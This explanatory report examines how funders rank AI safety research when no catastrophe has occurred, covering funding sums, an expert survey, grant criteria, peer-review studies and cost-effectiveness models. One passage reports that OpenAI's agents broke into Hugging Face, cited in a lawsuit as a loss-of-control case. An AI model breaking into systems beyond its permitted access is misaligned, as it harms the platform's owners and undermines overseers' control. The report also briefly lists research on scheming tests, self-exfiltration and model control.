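# How AI safety research is ranked for funding when the disaster it should prevent has never happened

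## Why this research is hard to rank

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Foundations, governments and AI companies pay for it, and they have to rank lines of research to decide which to fund next, because there is too little money and too few trained people to pursue them all. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) is the field's largest philanthropic funder. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that technical progress had earlier been limited by a lack of good research directions, but that by early 2025 the main limits were funding and talent.

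AI safety research is hard to rank because the worst outcome it addresses, a catastrophe caused by AI, has never occurred, and nobody can stage one as a test. Funders therefore cannot look back at past grants and see which prevented the most harm.

### What funders choose between

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) divides the technical work into 11 kinds and counts 80 papers across them that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, dealt with human feedback, a central method of alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and users intend). In its usual form, people judge a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The method weakens as models improve, because people cannot judge answers they do not understand. Some of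 the papers in this group try to get round that, for instance by having two copies of a model argue in front of a human judge.

Interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts a person can read, made up 24% of the papers. Robustness, meaning good behaviour on strange inputs, made up 13%. Evaluations, which test whether a system has a dangerous ability such as helping somebody make a pathogen, made up 11%. The most theoretical work, such as designs with a mathematical proof of how the system will behave, made up 3%. The researchers found no papers on controlling untrusted systems, meaning methods that keep a model harmless even if its aims are bad.

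The number of papers is only a rough guide to effort, because companies keep some work to themselves and the count is more than two years old. Control research has since spread outside the companies. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving names its grantee Redwood Research as the pioneer and adds that the UK government's AI Security Institute now does such work too. The count also left out security, which includes protecting a trained model from theft, though Coefficient Giving has paid think tanks to study it. Theory has received new funding as well. In September 2026, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman and the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch founded an institute for mathematical AI safety with a first $10 million from Coefficient Giving, as Jackson reported in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*.

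Delaney and colleagues made their count to help outside funders avoid paying for work the companies will do anyway. Human feedback makes chatbots more useful, so a company has a commercial reason to study it. They saw no such reason for companies to study three areas that have received little research: safety by design, the interaction of several AI systems, and small models that researchers build with a deliberate flaw to study it. They also warned that a gap in the literature is not enough to justify a grant, since their count doesn't measure how promising each approach is.

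### Who pays

Coefficient Giving's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2025 it gave more than $1 billion to all causes, including $157 million for technical AI safety through more than 200 grants. It gave $46 million for technical AI safety in 2024.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has promised far more money than it has paid out. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Bret Taylor, announced at least $1 billion over the following year for four programmes: life sciences, jobs, community projects and "AI resilience". This is a start on a pledge of $25 billion, without an end date, for curing diseases and AI resilience. Resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of the models themselves, so safety research will get only part of the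 resilience money, and the size of that part is unstated. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. On 1 October 2026 that essay was still the newest AI resilience item on the foundation's front page. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation paid out about $7.6 million for all purposes in 2024, the latest year with public tax data. Of that, $1 million went to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to alignment research at the University of California, Berkeley.

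The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a grant programme worth more than £27 million, with typical awards between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI supplies $7.5 million of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Leading AI developers and some philanthropic partners also share an AI Safety Fund, which has had just over $10 million since late 2023, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The News' *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker, has promised UK researchers computing time worth $50 million a year for five years. This tally excludes OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence, which buys tools, training and technical aid for essential services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion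 to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The largest unknown is how much the companies spend on their own safety teams, which Zaremba calls substantial without giving a sum.

The most convenient source on the smaller funds is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can per dollar. Its figures are often best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another.

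| Funder | Granted in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (two whole funds) | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| OpenAI Foundation (AI safety only) | $0 | $250M |

The $400 million figure is much larger than Coefficient Giving's own $157 million because it counts everything from two funds, including policy and training. The bulletin's rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, but the 2026 total is uncertain. The Longview forecast, for example, was made by doubling the half-year increase in a running total. Berger wrote in March that his organisation's AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, but according to Observer, it has since committed up to $160 million to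 Resolution, a new nonprofit for alignment research.

Larger sums are further off. Berger projects that fortunes made in AI will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes, but Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that this depends on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Stan also draws the awkward conclusion that independent scrutiny of the AI companies comes to depend on what those companies are worth.

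### The missing feedback

Coefficient Giving also pays for malaria control. In July 2026 it announced $1 billion for GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities (*Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*). Malaria occurs every year in many places, so a funder can give nets to some districts before others, compare the number of cases, and use the results to decide where next year's money goes.

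Even in malaria prevention, much of the everyday reporting uses a measurable proxy for the harm avoided. The Against Malaria Foundation's website lists 473,725,399 nets funded and 852,705,718 people protected. The second number is the first multiplied by 1.8, not a count of people. But researchers can check the calculation against illness and death because malaria keeps occurring.

AI safety funders have proxies for success but can't check them against disasters prevented. When Berger lists his organisation's successes, he measures global health in lives saved (more than 100,000), but for AI safety he cites a field that it helped to start and grantees who went on to do influential work. One of those grantees is MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, which reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full-time in the field. That is a real result about careers, but it doesn't show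 whether those careers have made a catastrophe less likely.

The disaster in question is a large-scale harm in which an AI system's own actions, or somebody's use of its abilities, are a necessary step. Delaney and colleagues divide such risks into accidents and misuse. The accident that researchers discuss most is loss of control, in which a highly capable system pursues aims its developers did not intend and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. Nothing of this kind has happened, but smaller incidents have. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general calls the break-in one of 80 cases of "loss of control" in a lawsuit, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He uses the phrase more loosely than this report does, since here control is lost only when people cannot get it back.

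When a disaster has never happened, funders have almost no evidence about which research helps prevent it. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year, and that a research programme, if it works, cuts this to 1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82% if the programme were useless and 90% if it worked, so a decade without one is only 1.1 times as likely if the programme works. For that ratio to reach 20, the funder would have to wait about 295 years without a catastrophe. A catastrophe would also be weak evidence, since one in any given year is only twice as likely if the programme is useless, and by then it would be too late to redirect the grants.

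### What a clean record proves

Engineers face the same difficulty with rare accidents, and statistics offers a way to say how much an unbroken safe record is worth. Let p be the chance of an accident in one year. If p stays the same and the years are independent, the chance of n years without an accident is (1 − p)^n. Now find the largest p at which such a clean run would still turn up one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solving gives

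p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate, so any higher rate would have made a record with no disasters quite surprising. The true rate could be far lower.

Reactor accident risk is measured per reactor-year, which is one reactor running for one year, so a hundred reactors collect 500 reactor-years in five years. If none has an accident, the 95% upper bound on the chance of one is about 0.6% per reactor-year. Five accident-free years from a single reactor would give a bound of about 45%. Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, AI has had about four years without a catastrophe, which gives a bound of 53% per year. Getting the bound under 1% would take 299 years without a catastrophe. The record so far rules out only a yearly chance above 53%, and hardly anyone thought it was that high.

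Reactors accumulate operating experience quickly because the years each one runs are added together. Counting every copy of every AI model in the same way would work only if the copies could fail separately. Copies of one model share their training and therefore their faults, and there is only one society in which to observe a society-wide harm.

The assumption of a constant rate is a bigger problem. Reactors of one design stay much the same from year to year, but AI models don't. The letter from Coefficient Giving reproduces a chart by the research group METR in which the software tasks that AI models can complete half the time grow from a few seconds' work to many hours'. If greater ability brings greater danger, early years are weak evidence about later ones. If the rate doubled each year, five years without a disaster would be compatible, on the same one-in-twenty standard, with a rate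 of about 87% in the fifth year, and would put no limit on the rate in the sixth. Doubling is an arbitrary choice, and better safeguards could lower the rate instead. We can't tell from a record with no disasters whether the rate is rising or falling.

### What funders use instead

Without outcomes to count, people who compare causes commonly fall back on three criteria. Importance is how much harm would be avoided by solving a research problem and using the solution. Tractability is how much progress a given sum buys. Neglectedness is how little money and labour the problem already receives, and it matters because the first grant in an empty field usually achieves more than the hundredth in a crowded one. Berger describes the goal of such comparisons as moving money until an extra dollar does roughly the same good wherever it goes.

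Neglectedness is the easiest criterion to quantify. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change in 2023, at $9–15 billion, was about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024, which implies that AI safety and security received roughly $450–750 million. This comparison is useful for weighing whole causes, but not for choosing between research areas such as interpretability and evaluations. It also doesn't show whether a problem gets little money because it has been overlooked or because it looks hopeless to the people best placed to judge.

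Tractability is a matter of judgment, and that judgment can change. Coefficient Giving admits it was slow to see that more capable AI models were making safety experiments more productive, and it more than tripled its technical grants once it recognized this. Importance is even harder to judge because it depends on the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Berger writes that for years he doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed, until the pace of AI progress changed his mind.

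A ranking by these criteria is only as good as the observations, experiments and proofs that support the claim that the research reduces the hazard. A rigorous experiment on today's models can still leave open whether the result holds on other systems, especially more capable ones. When OpenAI explained its gift to the Alignment Project, it argued for research that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". Such research is likely to have the least to show at first.

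The ranking therefore also covers how long a funder promises money and on what conditions the money continues. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made its first grant to what became MATS, giving $250,000 to a side project run by students. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. A funder who had asked for results within a year might have dropped it. But Berger chose the example afterwards, from among the grants whose projects grew, and grants that produced little may have looked much the same in their first year.

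## Ranking by expert scores and written criteria

A funder choosing among many lines of research needs comparable judgments of their importance and tractability. It can ask experts to score each research area, or it can write down criteria and judge every proposal by them. Either way, the funder has to say what it is looking for before it decides what to fund.

The argument for scoring grants against written criteria is stronger in AI safety than in most fields. A malaria funder who backs the wrong charity out of friendship will eventually see the mistake in the case counts, but an AI safety funder may never see it. The reasons for the grant are then almost the only thing anyone can examine, and others can examine them only if the grantmaker shares them. A grantmaker who used to work on interpretability can still favour it with a high score, but he has to make a written claim about it that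 a colleague can dispute. Publishing the scores also lets outsiders redo the arithmetic, see how many people contributed to each score, and repeat the exercise a few years later to find out which judgments have changed.

### The 2025 expert survey

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is a systematic attempt to rank 105 areas of technical research, grouped into 20 categories. It comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that published Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers. The team drew up the list of areas from existing overviews of the field's open problems and revised it after talking to about 15 experts. Between December 2024 and March 2025 they invited 515 researchers, chiefly people who had written papers the team picked as examples of work in each area. Of these, 53 (about 10%) rated at least one area. Respondents rated only the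 categories they knew, so the 546 assessments come to about five per area.

Each respondent rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that resolving a sub-area's core challenges and implementing the resulting solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, meaning the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. The statement on tractability was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" in addressing the sub-area's underlying challenges.

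O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers for each area and multiplied the two averages, which gives a score of at most 25. They left out 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either statement. These are the top five of the remaining 76:

| Place | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
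| 2 | Tests for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for scheming, deception, persuasion and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Overseeing and monitoring agents built on language models | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The top area is forecasting which new abilities appear as developers make models bigger. Scheming means a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate, and situational awareness means it has information about its own circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step.

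O'Brien and colleagues count nine of the top 15 areas as research on evaluating, detecting or monitoring. The bottom three areas are all in machine learning theory, and the study of how training algorithms reach a solution came last with a score of 4.67. They therefore advise funders with less than $10 million and a two-year horizon to pay for independent tests of dangerous abilities, tools that help people supervise capable models, and test environments where several AI systems interact.

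A separate list covers research that respondents thought important but hard to advance with that sum. The executive summary speaks of eight such areas, while the table of results has nine:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Place among 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
| Supply chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
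| Mechanistic understanding and limits of reasoning in language models | 5.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Confidential computing and environment isolation | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 52 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 39 |
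| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 47 |

Six of these are security problems, mostly about protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) from theft and tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting a model to report what it knows, even where its ordinary answers would mislead. Iterated distillation and amplification is a plan for training ever stronger models with the help of weaker ones. The summary counts eight areas and groups them under security engineering and deep understanding of models. Iterated distillation and amplification fits neither heading, so it is probably the one missing from that count. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger, multi-year programmes for the whole group.

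### How much weight the ranking can bear

Three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it 5. If one of them had given it 4, the average would have been 14/3, the score would have been 14/3 × 4.25 = 19.83, and the area would have ranked third. A 3 from that person would have put it sixth. Of the 76 scored areas, 29 have three or four importance ratings, including six of the top ten.

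Adding raters makes the ranks only somewhat more precise. The search for harmful abilities that a model has but does not show in tests came sixth, with 16 raters on each statement. Those raters agreed closely, with variances of 0.38 for importance and 0.20 for tractability, the lowest combined figure in the survey. If we treat the 16 as a random sample of experts and the two averages as independent, the 95% margin around the area's score of 18.59 is about 1.6 either way. Even this area, the best measured, could therefore rank anywhere from about third to fifteenth. The data support the claim that these experts put tests of dangerous abilities well above the theory of optimisation, but they don't show that one kind of test should come before another.

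The 53 respondents are the tenth of the invited researchers who answered, not a random sample. Most of them work in machine learning or computer science, and they rated areas close to their own work. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check whether people favoured their own field, because the answers were anonymous. Of the 53, 52 gave at least one area 4 or more on both statements, which O'Brien and colleagues read as a strong signal. But most groups of specialists would probably find something worth funding in their own subject.

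Multiplying importance by tractability gives the harm avoided per dollar if importance is the harm avoided for each share of a problem that researchers solve and tractability is the share that each dollar solves. Agreement scales don't measure these quantities. A respondent who is sure that the drop in risk would be significant gives importance a 5, whether the risk would fall by a tenth or by nine tenths. The importance statement is also about a finished solution in use, while the tractability statement is about progress towards one. For some problems, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, half a solution may be worth much less than half as much as a complete one.

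Because the threshold for severe harm is low enough to include accidents with 200 deaths, an area that would prevent such accidents can score as high as one that would prevent people from permanently losing control of AI. A funder who worries mainly about loss of control can't assume that the respondents had it in mind.

The scores don't measure neglectedness, because neither statement that respondents rated concerned the money an area already receives. O'Brien and colleagues still conclude that tests of dangerous abilities get too little money for their importance, because five of the 31 respondents who favoured such work wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. The scores also leave out any harm that the research itself might do. One respondent worried that work on the top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, would help developers build those abilities and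 so cancel some of the benefit.

Average scores can hide disagreement among experts. Twelve people rated work on AI designs that allow a mathematical proof of safe behaviour, and their averages of 3.92 for importance and 3.33 for tractability look like mild approval. But the variances were 2.63 and 2.97, the largest combined disagreement in the survey, so some respondents must have given ratings close to 5 and others close to 1. A funder who reads only the overall score of 13.06 learns that the area ranked 45th. The variances show that experts disagree about whether the approach is worth pursuing at all, which is a much better reason to look into it than its rank.

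Readers can see all of these weaknesses because O'Brien and colleagues published the number of raters, the averages and some of the variances, which would not exist to check if a grantmaker had relied on instinct.

### Slow work and the two-year question

Access control, which strictly limits who and what can reach a model's weights, tied for third on importance but ranked 44th overall because of its tractability rating of 2.75. Many accounts of how people might lose control of AI include a model copying itself onto outside computers. Research on preventing this had the same tractability rating and ranked 58th, one place below research on how people and AI work together.

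The wording of the tractability statement accounts for much of this. The budget of $10 million is small for security engineering, which spans hardware, software and machine learning, and the two-year limit is shorter than a doctorate. The advance also has to be "measurable". That suits tests of dangerous abilities, since each new test yields a count of tasks passed, but there is no agreed measure of success for research into what a model knows and does not report. A respondent who expected $10 million to produce a real but unmeasurable insight would, on a literal reading, have to disagree with the statement.

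The low marks may be right for a funder with $10 million and two years, but they are a poor guide for one with more. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, about 15 times the sum in the question, and the last of those millions might do the most good in areas that aren't at the top of the list. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they published the separate list of hard problems.

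Tractability doesn't explain the whole ranking, though. Research on why very large models generalise better than classical theory would predict scored 3.33 for tractability, a little above weight security, but only 2.00 for importance. Respondents thought funding would lead to progress but doubted that it would prevent harm. Some areas weren't ranked because too few people rated them, including all those under fairness, privacy, accountability and ethics, as well as tests of whether an AI system can do AI research itself. Respondents also proposed 16 research directions missing from the list of 105.

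### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

Funders can't choose individual projects using scores for whole research areas, so they need criteria that apply to a single proposal. The Alignment Project, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs for a coalition of governments, companies and philanthropies, is a well-documented example of a fund that uses such criteria. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

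Applicants began with a short form. It allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing and 200 on the budget, along with links to five earlier pieces of work. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists what reviewers looked for under five headings:

- **Relevance.** The research had to bear on the programme's priorities, which come down to stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and designing systems that don't attempt them.
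- **Feasibility.** Reviewers wanted clear objectives, a stated method, and a plan that the team could realistically finish within the time and budget.
- **Innovation.** The work had to go beyond a small improvement on what already exists.
- **Actionability.** There had to be tangible outputs and some account of who would use them, such as developers or regulators.
- **Capacity.** Reviewers checked the team's expertise and track record, the division of roles, and whether the budget made sense.

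AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) shows that a proposal had to pass on every assessment heading. When an applicant asked which heading counted most at the first stage, AISI said it judged proposals "holistically". It published no points or weights, so outsiders can see the questions but not how a given proposal fared on them. It also gave unsuccessful applicants no individual feedback.

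AISI's research sponsors, who are experts, judged the short forms and then each worked with shortlisted applicants for three or four weeks on the full proposal. AISI kept them off the final panel because advisers who have helped write a proposal tend to argue for it. A separate panel assessed the full applications, which also had to address the five headings, according to AISI's *How to apply*. A selection board then made the funding decisions, and any funder in the coalition could add scores by its own criteria.

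AISI made about 700 of its roughly 740 rejections at the first stage, based on at most 1,200 words and a list of earlier work per application. The published timetable left one week between the deadline and the first results, though AISI drew it up before it knew how many people would apply. Only the remaining 101 applications went through the more careful part of the process, with coaching, outside reviewers and a board, and AISI rejected 41 of them.

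None of the five headings covers how much the research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe, or whether somebody else would do the work anyway. Relevance comes closest to the first, but a proposal can be on topic and still matter little. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, and its *Assessment Criteria* include how important the results would be to society and how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without the grant. Proposals with a lot of commercial value do worse on the second point, which reflects the same worry that led Delaney and colleagues to count company papers.

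The rule that a proposal must pass on every heading protects a funder from brilliant plans that nobody can carry out, but it also favours proposals without obvious faults. If reviewers marked five headings from 1 to 5 with a pass mark of 3, a proposal with 5, 5, 5, 5 and 2 would fail, while one with five 3s would pass. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs ambitious research, is a partner in the Alignment Project. In its Safeguarded AI programme, ARIA also scores proposals against common criteria, but it expects them to "spike" on some and be weaker on others. Independent reviewers advise the programme director, who then recommends a set of projects that work well together.

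The Alignment Project did fund slow and theoretical work under its criteria. AISI says the 60 projects include mathematics, learning theory and economics. One grant goes to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to replace the usual training algorithms with one whose end point researchers can predict, so that developers could steer training towards safer models. In the expert survey, the study of how training algorithms reach their solutions came last of 76 areas. That ranking rests on three people's ratings, and a low-ranked area can contain a good project. Even so, a funder who had used the survey to screen proposals by area would not have read this one.

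### The dispute over rubrics

In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe argued bluntly for scoring grant applications in writing. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed for lack of money after the large AI safety funders turned it down. He said those funders judged most applications for AI governance work, meaning policy and political advocacy, by informal impression. When they refused his group, they gave general reasons, such as a high bar for advocacy groups or more promising work elsewhere, but no scores and no benchmark that it had missed.

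Green-Lowe compared this with his earlier job, where he spent five years refereeing grants for homelessness services. A written rubric gave a programme up to 3 points for enrolling its clients in health insurance, up to 8 for providing as many flats as it had promised, and so on. Independent judges scored what couldn't be counted, and the final scores were public. Green-Lowe wanted funders to calculate a total score and to explain in writing whenever they overruled it.

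A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker, replied that no functioning fund has formal criteria, and that his own fund deliberately uses people with different principles. Another fund manager had once suggested estimating the small reduction in the probability of disaster from each grant, but had come to think such estimates too hard to get right. A third grantmaker worried that groups would try to raise their scores by, for instance, booking hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. Grantmakers also pointed out that few capable people want the job full time, and that checking a part-timer's judgment takes as long as checking a full-timer's.

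AISI's programme and the NIH both use formal criteria, so the claim that no functioning fund does is wrong. But Green-Lowe also overstated his case. Coefficient Giving had published six things it considers in governance grants, including track record and cost-effectiveness. Long-Term Future Fund reviewers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average cleared a threshold. Neither funder had publicly stated what earns a point, and the Alignment Project has not either.

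Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the argument, and his evidence comes from one advocacy group, so it is of little use for judging how funders assess technical research. A rubric works well for homelessness because a bed for the night is what the funder wants to buy. A rubric that gave AI safety researchers points for papers would reward a proxy, and nobody can check how well that proxy tracks the harm avoided. This objection doesn't defeat the rule about overruling scores, because a funder who writes down why it went against a score leaves a prediction that others can review later, even if the score was a poor measure.

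### Whether review scores predict results

Medical research provides a large-scale test of expert scoring. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has used panels of scientists to score grant applications for decades. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) compared the scores of more than 130,000 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents that followed, controlling for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants, career stage and institution. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. So the panels saw something in the proposals beyond the applicant's reputation.

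Review scores can predict results on average across 130,000 grants and still be little help in choosing between two good proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity*, reanalyzed the 102,740 of those grants that scored in the best fifth and found that the scores poorly predicted which projects would do well. Funders have to choose within that range, since many now fund only one application in five or ten.

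*Low Agreement among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications* (Pier et al., 2018) describes an experiment in which 25 real cancer research applications were given to 43 experienced reviewers, following the NIH's procedure and written criteria. On average, two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. Reviewers also differed in how they turned strengths and weaknesses into a number, the step that a rubric is meant to standardise.

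This result is less bad than it sounds because all 25 applications were good. The NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. *When Zero May Not Be Zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) used real scores from the NIH and another American review body to show how selecting only strong proposals affects agreement between reviewers. Among the strongest proposals, agreement often fell to about zero, as in Pier's experiment. Across the full range, the paper's measure of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, was above 0.6. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but are close to guessing when they rank the strong ones.

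NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, ran a similar experiment in 2021, sending 10% of submitted papers to two separate committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees reached different decisions on 23% of these papers. They estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if the organisers ran the process again, and that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary. The Alignment Project was far more selective than NeurIPS, funding about one application in 13, and it had to judge plans, which is harder than judging finished papers.

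Reviewers may also mark down novel work, which a young field needs. Boudreau and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, had 142 medical researchers each score the same 15 proposals. The reviewers gave lower marks to highly novel proposals and to those closest to their own expertise. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH panel members instead favoured work related to their own. They were also better at telling which of those projects would succeed, and on balance their knowledge did more good than their bias did harm. It is therefore hard to guess whether respondents to the expert survey scored their own fields too generously or too harshly.

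All of these studies compare scores with publications, citations or other reviewers' opinions, but a heavily cited paper on AI safety may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If panels struggle to pick out the best proposals when researchers can count the results, there is no reason to expect them to do better in AI safety, where researchers can't count the catastrophes prevented.

Some funders use review only to remove weak proposals. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has long awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery among the proposals that its assessors find sound. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money according to how each of several recommenders would spend it, without combining their judgments into a shared score. AISI could cheaply test how much its final stage adds. In the next round, it could give most of the money to the panel's choices and some to shortlisted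 projects picked at random. A few years later, it could ask outside experts which projects had been worth funding, without telling them how each was chosen.

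## Ranking by estimated cost-effectiveness

A cost-effectiveness estimate is meant to show how much better one proposal is than another, and whether the difference is worth an extra $2 million, while a panel's scores only put proposals in order. It combines estimates of the chance that the research works, the harm it would avoid and its cost into expected value per dollar. Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. GiveWell compares malaria charities this way and can draw on field trials for many of its numbers, but in AI safety most of the numbers are guesses.

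People who make these estimates know this, but they argue that a funder who goes by intuition is guessing the same quantities without writing them down. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, argued that even when nobody knows how difficult a research problem is, funders have to decide anyway, so they already make implicit judgments about what is worthwhile, and those judgments may be wrong. Colleagues can dispute a written estimate just as they can a written score, and they can also change one input to see whether the ranking changes.

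Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, used to require that a grant do at least as much good as giving the money to very poor people. The average American's income is roughly 100 times that of someone who receives such a transfer, so staff estimated that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to the recipient. A grant that helped Americans therefore had to produce $100 of benefit for every $1 spent. GiveWell's best charities later looked 5 to 15 times better than cash transfers, which raised the bar towards 1,000. *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* collects 33 rough estimates that staff made before recommending grants, totaling $73 million, in American policy and scientific research. All 33 exceeded 100, but only eight reached 1,000.

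Every grant passed the lower bar, which looks suspicious, and Open Philanthropy thought the figures were too high. Staff made the estimates for grants they already wanted to fund, and often left out factors such as diminishing returns. Even on estimates that favoured them, most of the grants fell short of the higher bar, which made the organisation less confident about that part of its giving. None of the 33 was an AI safety grant.

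### Counting research years

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published one of the few worked models in this field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* compares programmes that draw people into safety research, such as prizes, workshops and courses. It counts the research they produce, in a unit it calls the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), and does not estimate how much each programme would lower the risk of catastrophe.

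One QARY is 2,000 hours of research done now by a scientist of average ability for machine learning, working at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when somebody designs inputs to fool it). Everything else counts for more or less than one by comparison. For each participant in a programme the analysts calculate

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · m(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 60 years.

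Here, s is the value of the person's job compared with a research scientist's, which is 10 for a professor and 0.1 for an engineer or a PhD student, and a is the person's ability, with 1 as the average. Inside the integral, h is the time spent on research, r the relevance of the topic, p productivity compared with the person's peak, d a discount for work done later, and m the chance that the person is still in AI. The analysts calculate the result with and without the programme, multiply the difference by the number of participants, and divide by the cost in millions of dollars.

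In a toy case, a programme spends $100,000 on 100 researchers, each of whom would otherwise spend 60 years on work of no use to safety. The programme gives each a 1% chance of switching to adversarial robustness. It therefore produces an expected 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per person, or 60 in total, which is 600 per million dollars.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a real programme, a competition at a leading conference to find trojans, which are hidden triggers that somebody plants in a model to make it misbehave. It cost $65,000, of which $50,000 was prize money. The analysts begin with the toy assumptions and replace them in stages:

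| What the analysts add | QARYs | QARYs per $1M |
|---|---|---|
| The competition's cost and number of entrants | 120 | 1,800 |
| Entrants' jobs and career prospects | 45 | 690 |
| Ability and relevance of their research | 360 | 5,500 |
| Productivity, leaving AI, discount for later work | 26 | 390 |

At 0.6 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) per entrant, a total of 120 QARYs corresponds to about 200 entrants. The total then falls because many of them were engineers, and each engineer counts as a tenth of a scientist.

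The jump to 360 comes from relevance. The Center rates trojan research at 10, ten times its rating for adversarial robustness. Its analysts guessed that the scientists, professors and students who entered already spent half their research time on trojans and half on topics rated 0.1, for an average of 5.05. They assumed that the competition would shift 2% of this research towards trojans and put the new average at 5.15, which fits if the 2% applies only to the half that wasn't on trojans yet. The competition's estimated lasting benefit therefore depends on a 0.1 increase in an average that the analysts guessed rather than measured.

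The final drop comes mostly from the discount. The analysts value research 20% less for each year further in the future it takes place, so 60 years of steady work count as about four and a half. The estimates for the other two programmes in the evaluation also fall by a factor of about 14, so the ranking doesn't change.

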